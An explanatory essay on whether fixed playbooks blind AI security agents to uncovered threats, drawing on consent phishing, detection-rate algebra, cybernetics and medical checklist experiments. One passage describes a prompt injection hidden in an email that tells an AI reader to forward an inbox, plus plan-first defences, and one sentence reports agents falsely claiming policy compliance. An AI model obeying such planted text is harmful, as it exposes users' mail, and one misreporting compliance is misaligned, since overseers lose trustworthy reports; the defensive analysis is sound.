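# Do Rigid Procedures Make AI Agents Blind to Threats Outside the Procedure?

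## What a rigid procedure is and how it can miss a threat

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. Organisations that use agents usually write down some of the steps in advance, partly so that the agent behaves the same way each time and partly so that someone can check afterwards what it did. A procedure is a set of steps that people fix before they know the situation, such as a checklist, a scripted workflow or a computer security playbook. The worry is that an agent held to a procedure will miss a threat that the procedure doesn't cover. People who share this worry often conclude that agents need fewer limits, but that doesn't necessarily follow.

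### A reported email

A company's security operations centre (the team that watches its computers for attacks and responds to them) might use an agent to handle emails that staff report as suspicious. The agent follows a playbook, a procedure for handling one type of security alert. It checks the sender, link and attachment, and closes the ticket if it finds nothing wrong.

An employee reports a message about a shared payroll document. The sender's domain belongs to a real business and passes the standard authentication tests. The link leads to Microsoft's own sign-in page, and there is no attachment, so the agent closes the ticket as harmless. But before she reported the message, the employee had clicked the link, signed in on the genuine page and pressed "Accept" to let an app with a bland name read and send her mail, which gave the attacker who owns the app access to her mailbox.

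The company is invented, but the attack is real and is called consent phishing. It abuses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application access to an account on another without sharing the password. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), the victim approves the request on a legitimate permission screen, and the attacker never needs the password. Check Point's *Attackers Are Turning Microsoft’s Trusted Login System Into Their Latest Phishing Weapon* describes a campaign in June and July 2026 that sent more than 200 such emails, disguised as notifications from the personnel department, to about 120 organisations. IRONSCALES, an email security vendor, examined a similar message to an IT director that also passed the sender checks.

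Real playbooks contain more than three checks. Microsoft's phishing playbook lists OAuth consent grants among the things to investigate "if credentials may have been exposed". The employee typed her password only into Microsoft's own page, so an agent that took this condition literally would skip the step, though an experienced analyst would probably check the grants anyway. Microsoft also publishes a separate playbook for app-consent attacks, which covers this attack at length.

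A threat is covered if some step of the procedure is there to find it, and uncovered if no step is. The same attack is therefore covered under one playbook and, on a literal reading, uncovered under the other. Some uncovered threats are new, such as zero-day attacks, which use a flaw that the defenders do not know about at the time. Others are already known, including consent phishing, which has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Check Point reports that would-be attackers can now rent consent phishing as a service. The agent missed the attack because the report arrived as a phishing email and went to the phishing playbook.

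### Degrees of rigidity

The designers of a guided agent set its steps, or their order, in advance. An open-ended agent receives a goal and tools and chooses its own steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes nearly the same distinction but calls guided systems "workflows" and reserves "agents" for open-ended ones, though it notes that some Anthropic customers use "agent" for both. Both kinds need a scaffold, the software that gives the language model prompts, tools and a loop in which to act. Developers also call this a harness, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says the terms confuse even practitioners.

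How strictly an agent must follow a procedure depends largely on where the procedure sits in the scaffold. The company can write the phishing playbook as code. The program then calls the model separately to judge the sender, the link and the attachment, and the model can't skip a check or add one. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that only this arrangement guarantees that a step runs, because a loop in a program runs as many times as its author specified, while a language model picks its next action by sampling from a probability distribution. Each of the model's choices therefore has some chance of going wrong, and those chances compound over a long task.

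The company can instead write the same checks into the prompt and let the model run the loop, but steps in a prompt constrain the agent much less. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested agents in 65 company environments, each with a policy handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and the best system passed 36.2% of trials. Typical failures included ignoring or skipping checks and falsely claiming to have complied. A three-line playbook is far easier to follow than a hundred pages, and Qi and colleagues grant that a capable model will keep to a three-step recipe most of the time. Even so, an experiment in which researchers tell an agent to follow a procedure is weak evidence about rigidity unless they also check that it complied. An agent that departs from the procedure may miss a threat by skipping the sender check, or it may find one by looking through the list of approved apps and noticing the attacker's.

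With the least guidance, the agent has only a goal (find out whether this email did any harm) and tools for searching mail, sign-in records and app permissions. It can check the permissions but doesn't have to.

Many designs mix these approaches. The program that Qi and colleagues propose can contain an open-ended but length-capped step, such as exploring some code for security problems, and they accept that a self-directed agent may suit purely exploratory work. The triage agent that Microsoft sells for reported phishing reasons over the evidence without a script, but Microsoft has fixed in advance which alerts start it, which data it may read and which verdicts it may return.

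*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents in real use between April and November 2025 and found that most were guided. Sixteen of its 20 case studies used predefined workflows. One team let its agent explore without constraint, but only in an isolated test environment. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a human stepped in. These shares are a rough guide at best, because many participants came through the researchers' own networks and models have improved a good deal since.

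### Where a threat gets lost

An uncovered threat can drop out of sight at four points: collection, noticing, reporting and action.

Collection fails when the agent never has the relevant data. In the phishing case, the key record is a "Consent to application" entry in the company's audit log. Microsoft warns that there is nothing to investigate if nobody turned auditing on before the attack. Even with auditing on, the entry can take between 30 minutes and 24 hours to appear in a search, so an agent that closes tickets within minutes could search the right log and find nothing. The agent may also lack access to the record. For email alerts, Microsoft gives its triage agent data from its email-protection product, but the permissions that users have granted to apps are stored in the identity system. The remedies are better logging, longer retention and wider read access, because freedom to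 choose steps helps only if the record exists and the agent is allowed to open it.

An agent can have the evidence of a threat and still not recognise it. In the message that IRONSCALES analysed, the link itself contained the request for permissions, hidden among roughly 80 meaningless parameters. A check of the domain's reputation would have passed the link because the domain really was Microsoft's. Psychologists call a related failure in people inattentional blindness, in which someone misses something visible because their attention is on another task. Extra logging doesn't help when the agent already has the evidence. It might help to ask a broader question, such as what the link would have the user do, or to add a second reader who has no checklist. Many security teams also practise threat hunting, which means searching records for signs of an attack that has raised no alert.

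Reporting fails when the agent notices the odd permission request but doesn't report it, perhaps because its task was to judge the email and the email contained no malware. Microsoft's triage agent classifies each alert as a real threat or a false alarm, and resolves the false alarms itself. It explains every verdict, but a remark in the explanation of a resolved alert helps only if an analyst opens it. The agent needs a place to record observations that fit neither verdict, an instruction to use it, and a person who reads them.

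When an agent doesn't report a threat, an observer cannot tell whether it noticed the threat and kept quiet or never noticed it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, counts a missing report as an omission only if the same model reports the same signal under an open instruction. This rules out the possibility that the model was unable to detect the signal, but it cannot prove that the model registered the signal during the narrow task.

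Action fails when the agent reports the attack but none of its permitted responses can stop it. The usual response to a phished account is to reset the password. According to the FBI notice, that does not end this intrusion, because the attacker's app holds its own token, a digital pass that works until someone revokes it. Microsoft advises disabling the app rather than deleting it, because a deleted app can come back when another user approves it. An agent allowed only to delete emails and reset passwords would complete its playbook and leave the attacker in the mailbox. The company could let the agent disable apps or have it hand the case to someone who can. Microsoft's triage agent takes the second approach, leaving a confirmed attack open for an analyst.

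Only a failure to act gives a reason to widen what an agent may change, and even then a handover may be enough. An agent that fails to collect, notice or report signs of a threat needs more freedom to read records, ask broader questions and pass on what it finds. Read-only access allows most of this. It has its own dangers, because the agent sees more confidential material and more text written by attackers, but they are smaller than the dangers of letting an agent disable accounts on its own judgement. People who call for more "autonomy" tend not to distinguish freedom to look from freedom to make changes.

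### Detection rates and false alarm rates

The detection rate is the share of real threats that an agent reports. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it reports as threats. Both matter for reported email because 90% of emails reported as phishing are harmless and an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to confirm that one is harmless, according to Microsoft figures cited in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025).

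Suppose that staff report 1,000 emails, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are attacks, and that five of the attacks are consent requests, which the guided agent's procedure doesn't cover. (The numbers are made up, except for the 90% share of harmless emails.) The guided agent catches all 95 covered attacks and none of the five uncovered ones, for a detection rate of 95%. An open-ended agent catches 90 of the 95 and four of the five, for a rate of 94%. The guided agent has a slightly higher overall rate even though it misses every consent request. An overall detection rate therefore can't show whether a procedure makes an agent miss threats outside it, so a test has to report the rate for uncovered threats separately.

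False alarms complicate the comparison further. If the guided agent wrongly flags 2% of the harmless emails and the open-ended agent wrongly flags 10%, they produce 18 and 90 false alarms respectively. At half an hour each, the open-ended agent's extra false alarms take 36 hours of analysts' time. Whether catching four consent attacks justifies spending those hours and missing five more ordinary attacks depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A break-even formula can make this trade-off exact.

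### Why organisations use procedures

Consistency is the most familiar reason to use a rigid procedure. Microsoft presents its triage agent partly as a way to stop alerts from getting different verdicts depending on how someone evaluates them. Agents can be inconsistent too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times out of three only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed). A fixed sequence removes variation in which steps happen, though the model's judgement at each step can still vary.

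Procedures also make auditing easier. Microsoft's app-consent playbook includes a checklist, which the company suggests for highly regulated environments where staff may have to verify the steps they took. An open-ended agent can log its actions just as fully, but the auditor has no checklist to compare the log with and must judge whether the agent's steps were sensible.

The gain in speed can be large. Dropzone AI's *From SOAR to Agentic SOC*, a blog post from a company that sells agents as a replacement for playbooks, credits automated playbooks with cutting some lookups from 15 or 20 minutes to seconds. (SOAR, for "security orchestration, automation and response", is the class of software that runs them.)

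A less obvious reason for a rigid procedure is that it helps the agent resist manipulation, and this reason bears most directly on missed threats. To judge a suspicious email, the agent has to read text the attacker wrote. A language model may treat text in a document as an instruction, and an attack that exploits this is called a prompt injection. The payroll email could contain a hidden line telling any AI system that reads it to forward the employee's inbox to an outside address. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends that an agent write its entire plan before it reads anything untrusted and then keep the plan unchanged. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that injected text then cannot make the agent use a tool outside the plan, but can still alter what the agent feeds into the tools in the plan. So the hidden line could not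 get the inbox forwarded, but it might get the agent to check the wrong link.

Because this defence stops incoming text from extending the plan, it also stops the agent from following up clues in that text. A good investigator who saw a permission request in the link would go on to check which apps the employee had approved. The design forbids that extra step because untrusted material would have prompted it, so some of the rigidity that critics complain about is deliberate.

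### The claim under test

Dropzone AI argues that "static playbooks cannot reason through ambiguity or adapt to novel threats", and instead offers agents that choose each step based on what they have found so far. Microsoft similarly describes its phishing agent as reasoning from context instead of relying on "static rules or predefined inputs". A former attacker writing for Microsoft makes a more substantial argument. He recalls that effective phishing often used clean domains, links and attachments, so the danger lay in what the message was trying to get the reader to do. The payroll email was dangerous for the same reason.

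Sellers of security products make this claim more often than anyone else, and they profit if customers believe it. The claim may still be true, but their profit motive is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell.

In Dropzone AI's comparison, a playbook system that meets a novel threat "escalates to human analyst". If that always happened, rigidity would take up analysts' time but let few attacks through. But the phishing agent had no reason to escalate, because every check came back clean. A procedure hands a case over when a step returns an error or an unclear result. An attack gets through when every step returns a clear answer and none of them concerns that attack. Much of the case for or against rigid procedures depends on how often threats they don't cover trigger a check meant for something else, which is an empirical question.

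The claim is also not true by definition, because an agent following a procedure may come across a threat that no step covers while doing something else. Even if guided agents do miss more of these threats, we would still need evidence that open-ended agents find them, with a tolerable false alarm rate and without falling for instructions planted in what they read.

The evidence on these points includes mathematical theory, experiments on doctors and intelligence analysts who worked with and without a fixed procedure, and tests of intrusion detectors on attacks they had no rule for. Researchers have also given language models deliberately narrow tasks and compared guided with open-ended agents on security and software benchmarks. Accident investigators have documented what happened when a procedure did not fit the situation.

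## What theory predicts about fixed procedures and open-ended search

Whether a procedure raises or lowers an agent's overall detection rate depends on what share of the threats the agent meets falls outside the procedure. Simple algebra gives the share above which an open-ended agent detects more threats than a guided one.

### The break-even share

Suppose the same language model works through the same events twice, once as a guided agent and once as an open-ended one. The letters below stand for the share of threats it detects each time, and the example percentages are invented.

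| | Covered threats | Uncovered threats |
|---|---|---|
| Guided agent | a (95%) | b (20%) |
| Open-ended agent | c (85%) | d (50%) |

If q is the share of all threats that are uncovered, the guided agent's overall detection rate is (1 − q)a + qb and the open-ended agent's is (1 − q)c + qd. Provided that a is larger than c and d is larger than b, the guided agent has the higher rate when

q < (a − c) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]

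The procedure gains a − c on covered threats and loses d − b on uncovered ones. In the example, the gain is 10 points and the loss is 30, so the break-even share is 10/40, or 25%. If 10% of threats are uncovered, the guided agent detects 87.5% of all threats and the open-ended agent detects 81.5%.

In the earlier example of 100 email attacks, the break-even share is about 6.2%. The procedure did not cover five of the attacks, so the guided agent did slightly better. If two more of the ordinary attacks had been consent requests, it would have done worse.

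The gain on covered threats should be largest in routine work. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which describes a system for assigning customs codes to goods, repeats practitioners' argument that fixed workflows give less variable results when the stages of a task are stable and known in advance. Open-ended agents may also drift from their original instructions, which would lower c. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a theoretical paper, warns that these instructions can influence an agent less as a long task goes on. But a capable model might run all the obvious checks without a procedure. The gain would then be close to zero, and even a small share of uncovered threats would favour the open-ended agent.

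The formula treats all threats as equally harmful. If missing an uncovered threat does k times as much harm as missing a covered one, the formula should use k(d − b) instead of d − b. If k is 5, the break-even share in the example falls from 25% to about 6%.

q is the hardest of these numbers to measure. An organisation learns about threats its procedure doesn't cover mainly from attacks that are discovered later. Some are never discovered, so estimates of q from its own records will tend to be too low.

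### Missing a threat and being blinded to it

To show that a procedure makes an agent miss uncovered threats, a researcher has to find that b, the share of these threats the agent finds with the procedure, is lower than d, the share it finds without the procedure. A low b alone is not enough. For example, an agent that finds only 20% of uncovered threats with the procedure might also find only 20% without it, because the threats are hard to spot or the relevant records are missing.

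The comparison must therefore use the same model with the same records, tools and time, and change only the procedure. If the open-ended agent also gets access to more logs, a higher detection rate may come from the extra logs. The size of the gap between the agents also affects the break-even share. If the open-ended agent in the table had found 25% of uncovered threats instead of 50%, the break-even share would have been 67%, even though the guided agent was no better at finding them than before.

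A procedure can also raise b if a routine step leads the agent to open a revealing log that an open-ended agent would not have opened. If b is at least as high as d and the procedure also helps with covered threats, the guided agent does better for any value of q.

Freedom doesn't guarantee a high d either. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated company's resources for 132 months, as business conditions turned from good to bad. The human player prepared by building up more than $150 million in cash. Most of the agents could have prepared too but stayed near their initial $15 million, and only one built a comparable reserve and survived the downturn. Running a company is a different task from spotting attacks, so this is indirect evidence about d.

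### The cost of false alarms

In security work, harmless events vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false reports than true ones. Suppose an agent reviews 100,000 events, ten of which are attacks, and catches all ten. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events, it makes about 1,000 false reports, and 99% of its reports are false. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it makes about ten false reports, and half of its reports are false. Overlooking how rare attacks are is an example of the base-rate fallacy.

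Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that watches computers for attacks. He imagined a small office network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, about 58% are still real. But if it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false, though he had no experiments on security staff.

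Open-ended search is likely to suffer most from false alarms. Few harmless events match a narrow check, such as whether an attachment is known malware, and designers can test the check on past traffic before they use it. An agent looking for anything suspicious can be misled by harmless events in many more ways. If it asks 20 independent questions about each event, each with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it will make about 200 false reports per 100,000 events. A procedure with 20 such checks would make as many, but its designers could measure each check and drop the worst, which they can't do with questions the agent invents as it goes.

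Older security software shows the same pattern. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2020) write in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* that anomaly detectors, which flag departures from normal behaviour, usually raise more false alarms than signature detectors, which match known attacks. They recommend using both together. A company could likewise run a procedure and then an open-ended search. This would keep the procedure's gain on the threats it covers, but the search would add its own false alarms.

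An agent can also raise its detection rate by reporting more. As Axelsson points out, a detector that flags everything catches every intrusion, and one that flags events at random half the time catches half of them. So a higher d for the open-ended agent is evidence of better noticing only if the guided agent couldn't match it by reporting more readily without raising more false alarms than the open-ended agent.

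False alarms are much less of a problem when somebody has already picked out the suspicious events. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 reported emails were attacks, so a 1% false alarm rate on the other 900 would produce only nine false alarms. Open-ended search therefore looks more practical for reported emails than for a company's entire logs. A language model can also investigate a suspicion further before reporting it, which should remove some false alarms but uses more computing time.

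We can compare false alarms with missed attacks by measuring both in analysts' hours. In the email example, the open-ended agent caught four more consent attacks than the guided agent, but it missed five more ordinary attacks and its false alarms took up 36 more hours. If each missed ordinary attack creates 20 hours of work, the extra misses and false alarms add up to 136 hours. The open-ended agent is then worth using only if each missed consent attack creates more than 34 hours of work.

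### Requisite variety

Several recent papers on AI agents appeal to the law of requisite variety. Ashby (1956) explained the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they cross gives the outcome. The regulator's goal is to get the same good outcome every time.

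Suppose that no response has the same outcome against two different disturbances. With r disturbances and c responses, the regulator then can't reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c, a result Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". For example, a regulator with three responses to twelve disturbances can't get below four different outcomes, of which at most one is the good one.

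A phishing agent that can only delete emails and reset passwords has too few responses in this sense. The regulator must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. Three pass-or-fail checks can produce eight combinations of results, and an agent that sees only those results has no basis for treating two emails with the same combination differently. The malicious payroll email passed every check, as a genuine one would have.

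Ashby's law limits procedures, but it doesn't show that fixed steps are the problem. In Ashby's first example, the regulator wins every time by following a fixed rule that assigns a column to each row. A playbook with a suitable branch for every threat would satisfy the law in the same way. The law limits any agent that has too few distinctions or responses, whether or not it chooses its own steps.

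A short list of responses can be enough when one response deals with many threats. In Ashby's example, a tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of blows and bites. Similarly, a company that stops its staff from approving outside apps blocks a whole family of consent attacks without having to recognise each email. Ashby's more general formula for the law of requisite variety allows for this, but people often quote a simpler version, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects that version, giving the counterexample of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment by either increasing or decreasing its random movement.

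Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" that may lead designers to overlook other ways of controlling a system. Ashby himself wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", since it concerns the possible arrangements of a table. Evidence is still needed to determine whether a particular procedure resembles that table.

More freedom doesn't necessarily supply the missing variety either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that the law concerns only what a system will do, not what it can do. An open-ended agent gains nothing from being able to search app permissions if it never does so. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* adds that an agent with very many options has to use some of its capacity to choose among them.

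*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested the idea on language models that judge whether a piece of work follows its instructions. The study varied how many of the instructions' constraints the judge saw. Showing it more constraints helped a lot at first and then very little. The study's measure of the feedback loop rose from −0.120 with none of the constraints to +0.042 with 63% of them, and only to +0.048 with all of them.

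The law also implies that overseers need more varied checks for an agent that chooses its own steps, because it behaves in more varied ways. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues from this that occasional audits can't be the only oversight of such agents, though it describes the argument as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". A company that frees its agent to meet more varied threats may therefore have to spend more on supervising it.

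### The closed-world assumption

When the phishing agent closes a ticket because every check came back clean, it infers from the lack of evidence for an attack that there was no attack. Computer scientists call this kind of inference the closed-world assumption. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) illustrates it with an airline's database. A user who finds no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that there is no such flight. Under the open-world assumption, the user can't tell from the missing entry whether the flight exists.

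Reiter stressed that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the subject. That is reasonable for an airline, which decides what flights exist and records them all. A security team has no complete list of possible attacks. Unless a playbook covers every way an email could do harm, clean results therefore do not show that the email is harmless.

The closed-world assumption can even produce a contradiction. Reiter gives the example of a database that contains "A or B" but doesn't imply either one alone. Under the assumption, both are false, although at least one must be true. An agent could make the same mistake when investigating a leak that must have come from one of two accounts. If its checks can't show which one, and it clears every account not proven to be the source, it will clear both.

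A procedure can avoid the closed-world assumption if its designers add a verdict such as "no covered threat found" and send some of those cases for further examination. Sending all of them would hand most of the work back to the analysts. An open-ended agent also has to stop somewhere, and when it closes a ticket it assumes that whatever it didn't look at was harmless. With a procedure, though, a reviewer can read the list of checks and work out what it leaves out.

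### Attackers who learn the procedure

So far q has been fixed, as it might be for equipment faults or bad weather. But attackers can learn which methods a procedure catches and switch to others. Axelsson expected that vendors wouldn't be able to keep the signatures in commercial detectors secret, and that the more capable intruders would vary their methods to avoid matching them. So q is likely to rise the longer a procedure stays in use unchanged.

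With the percentages in the table, the guided agent detects more threats than the open-ended agent until q, the share of threats outside the procedure, reaches 25%. If attackers adapt until q is 40%, the guided agent detects 65% of all threats and the open-ended agent detects 71%. If every attacker uses a route outside the procedure, the rates fall to 20% (b) and 50% (d). The guided agent's advantage on covered threats hardly matters against attackers who know the procedure well, although the procedure may still force them to use more difficult or expensive methods.

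Learning how a screening procedure will treat him doesn't always help an attacker. *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) models an airport that searches passengers more thoroughly if a computer rates them as high-risk. Critics had argued that terrorists could use trial flights to find out whom the computer would flag. In one worked example, the computer has a 60% chance of flagging a lone attacker. He has a 15% chance of getting through the thorough search and an 80% chance of getting through the basic one. He attacks only if he thinks his chance of success is at least 25%. Without a trial run, he estimates his chance at 41% and goes ahead. With a trial run, he gives up if the computer flags him, and the overall probability of a successful attack falls to 32%.

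Martonosi and Barnett note that similar examples exist for groups of attackers. But the result depends on attackers giving up when their chance of success looks too low. A phisher usually loses little when an email fails and can send another, so the critics' argument seems stronger for email than for airports.

Attackers can also learn the open-ended agent's weaknesses. Even without a written playbook, a model tends to have habits, and an attacker with access to the same product can test messages on it until one passes. Because the agent follows clues in what it reads, an attacker can also plant false clues or hidden instructions. Axelsson noted a similar weakness in anomaly detectors, which an attacker can gradually train to accept his activity as normal. The open-ended agent's 50% is therefore no more permanent than the guided agent's 95%. A fair test would let attackers adapt to each agent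 and then compare the results.

If attackers can predict the checks, the company can randomize some of them without giving the agent more freedom. Los Angeles International Airport took this approach to its security checks, according to a Newsweek report that readers discussed on Schneier on Security's *Randomness at Airport Security* (2007). A security team could have its agent pick a random 5% of the tickets that would otherwise close as harmless and examine them fully, including the apps the employee has approved. An attacker who sent 20 consent emails that staff reported would face a 64% chance that at least one got the full examination, even if he knew the whole procedure.

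## Experiments with checklists in medicine

The break-even formula requires detection rates with and without a procedure, both for threats the procedure covers and for threats it omits. An experiment on medical students in Berlin measured all four rates, with illnesses in place of threats. Medicine is a simpler test than security in one respect, because a disease can't adapt to evade a checklist.

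### A list that sometimes omitted the answer

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) asked 90 fourth-year students to diagnose six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Each case opened with a 30-second video of an actor. The student could then order any of 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or a heart tracing, and name a diagnosis when ready.

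The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. A control group of 30 only had to give a final diagnosis. Another 31 had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before deciding. The remaining 29 did the same with an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses, which left out the correct one for three of the six patients. The list had two versions, so each correct diagnosis appeared for some students and not for others. The researchers warned students that the list might be incomplete and let them give answers that weren't on it.

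| | Correct diagnosis | Confidence (10–100) | Tests ordered | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 49% | 59 | 24 | 2:59 |
| Instruction to write down alternatives | 53% | 65 | 22 | 3:28 |
| List with the answer | 75% | 73 | 23 | 3:52 |
| List without the answer | 43% | 68 | 23 | 4:20 |

Students did far better than the control group when the answer was on the list. They did slightly worse when it was missing, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 60% of the time (P = 0.602). The difference of six percentage points amounts to about five of the 87 diagnoses in each list condition. After adjusting for the difficulty of the cases, Kämmer and colleagues estimated a loss of 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9. They had chosen the number of students to detect large effects, so they could easily have missed a small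 harm.

Students given the list ordered about as many tests as the control group, and the tests were just as relevant. Students with an incomplete list still wrote the right illness in their notes in 66% of cases, compared with 69% for students who were only told to write down alternatives. But the students with the incomplete list gave the right final answer in 43% of cases, compared with 53% for the others. If an incomplete list does harm, it may do so late, by drawing people towards a listed diagnosis after they have written down the right one, though the numbers are too small to establish this.

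Students with a list were also more confident, by about ten points after adjustment, whether or not the list included the correct diagnosis. Those with an incomplete list were therefore more confident than the control group but no more accurate. A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis has less reason to ask a colleague, much as the phishing agent had no reason to escalate an email that passed every check. Writing down alternatives may explain part of the increase, since students who did only that also reported somewhat higher confidence, though the difference was not significant.

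### How often the list would have to fail

The control group saw the same patients without a list, so its 49% accuracy is the baseline for both listed and unlisted illnesses. Accuracy was 26 points higher when the list included the correct diagnosis and 6 points lower when it didn't. On these raw averages, a list improves overall accuracy unless it omits the correct diagnosis in more than about 81% of cases (26/32). A list compiled by competent doctors should omit it far less often.

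The 81% is a rough figure, and it depends heavily on the assumptions behind it.

| Assumption | Gain if listed | Loss if unlisted | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages against the control group | 26 | 6 | 81% |
| Estimates adjusted for difficulty | 23 | 3 | 88% |
| Raw averages against the group that wrote down alternatives | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Pessimistic ends of both confidence intervals | 11 | 15 | 42% |
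| Students may answer only from the list | 26 | 49 | 35% |

The instruction to write down alternatives is arguably a fairer comparison for the list than the control group is, because the students with a list also had that instruction. The row with the pessimistic ends is more extreme than a 95% interval would be, because both estimates would have to be far off at once. At the optimistic end, an incomplete list does no harm, so a list is worth using no matter how often it omits the answer.

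The last row of the table is hypothetical, but it comes closest to a rigid procedure. The students could ignore the list's suggestions. If they had to answer from the list, they would get every unlisted illness wrong, and the break-even share would fall to about 35% even if they still got 75% of the listed ones right. Most of the list's tolerance for omissions therefore comes from the students' freedom to go beyond it. An agent whose code runs three checks and accepts only their results doesn't have that freedom.

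If missing an unlisted illness did five times as much harm as missing a listed one, the 81% would fall to 46%.

A list may remind fourth-year students of illnesses that an experienced doctor would think of anyway. If experienced doctors' gain were only 5 points instead of 26 and the loss stayed at 6, the break-even share would be about 45%. They might also be quicker to abandon a list that didn't fit, which would raise that share.

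All six patients had the same symptom, and they had common illnesses with fairly typical signs. The answers omitted from the list included conditions that students learn early, such as pneumonia. A real list is more likely to leave out a rare disease, which a doctor could miss with or without the list. The experiment also had no healthy patients, so it can't show how a list affects false alarms.

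### Missing what is in plain view

Kämmer's students were looking for whatever explained the patient's symptom. Radiologists often have a narrower task, such as searching a scan for one kind of abnormality, and can miss something large elsewhere in the image. Psychologists usually attribute these misses to inattentional blindness.

In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, and placed a picture of a gorilla in the last set. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists missed it, according to Hults, Ding and colleagues' 2024 review of 14 papers, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. In the phishing example's terms, they had collected the evidence but failed to notice it.

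Radiologists searching for lung nodules can miss a tumour, which, unlike a gorilla, they have a duty to report. In *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021), 50 radiologists did the same task of marking lung nodules, and the final scan also contained a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. When asked directly afterwards whether the scan had shown signs of breast cancer, 33 of the 50 (66%) said no. Since the question was direct, it is unlikely that they had seen the mass but kept quiet because it wasn't part of the task.

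Williams and colleagues then showed the scan to 30 other radiologists and asked which abnormalities it contained. Only one (3%) missed the mass, compared with 66% of the radiologists given the narrower task. But the second group chose answers from a short list that included a breast mass, so the difference may not be due only to the narrow task. The experiment compares a procedure that leaves out a threat with one that names it. It doesn't show how many radiologists would have found the mass if asked to report anything wrong.

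Other results in the review suggest that open search can miss a lot. In a study by Garg and others, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading of brain scans missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 of the 60. De Cassai and others asked 699 anaesthetists and trainees to point out remarkable findings in a set of surgical cases, and only 34 (about 5%) mentioned a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray.

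A narrow focus doesn't always do measurable harm. In an experiment on abdominal scans by Williams and others, which Hults and colleagues also review, some radiologists believed the patients were donating a liver and others believed they were donating a kidney. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but did not find a significantly larger share of its abnormalities. Radiologists are supposed to report unexpected findings whatever the reason for the scan, and those in the experiment may have been looking for them anyway.

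Studies of surgical displays come closer to the comparison the formula requires, because they give people the same task with and without guidance. Dixon and others had surgeons and trainees steer a camera through a model cadaver that contained a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. Some had an ordinary camera view, while others had an overlay that outlined the important arteries and nerves. Those with the overlay steered more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of the 17 who had the ordinary view. Marcus and others found a similar pattern with a surgical clip. Nine of ten people noticed it without guidance, compared with two to four of ten with each of four kinds of guidance.

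Hughes-Hallett and others found no such effect when 73 surgeons and trainees only watched a recorded operation, but workload did affect what they noticed. Of those who had to count instrument movements, 8% noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those who simply watched. The overlay may therefore have done harm in the earlier studies mainly because managing it took effort. The groups were small, and an overlay is not a sequence of steps, but these are the clearest signs in the medical research that people can do the main task better with guidance while noticing less of everything else.

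### A stray sentence in a report

Most of this research concerns images, but Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, tested doctors on text. They gave 90 physicians four radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report had an out-of-place sentence in a passage about the patient's bones. For 46 of the physicians, the sentence was a normal result from an eye examination, and 10 of them flagged it. For the other 44, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 flagged it.

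The out-of-place medical sentence was much easier to overlook, as one might expect of an anomaly that resembles its surroundings. A consent-phishing email is harder to spot than a crude one for the same reason. But Kates and colleagues never asked the doctors whether they had seen the sentence. A doctor might have noticed a normal eye examination and not thought it worth mentioning in an answer about abnormalities, so the 22% could partly reflect a failure to report. Of the 43 doctors who flagged a sentence, only one said they would contact the radiology department about it.

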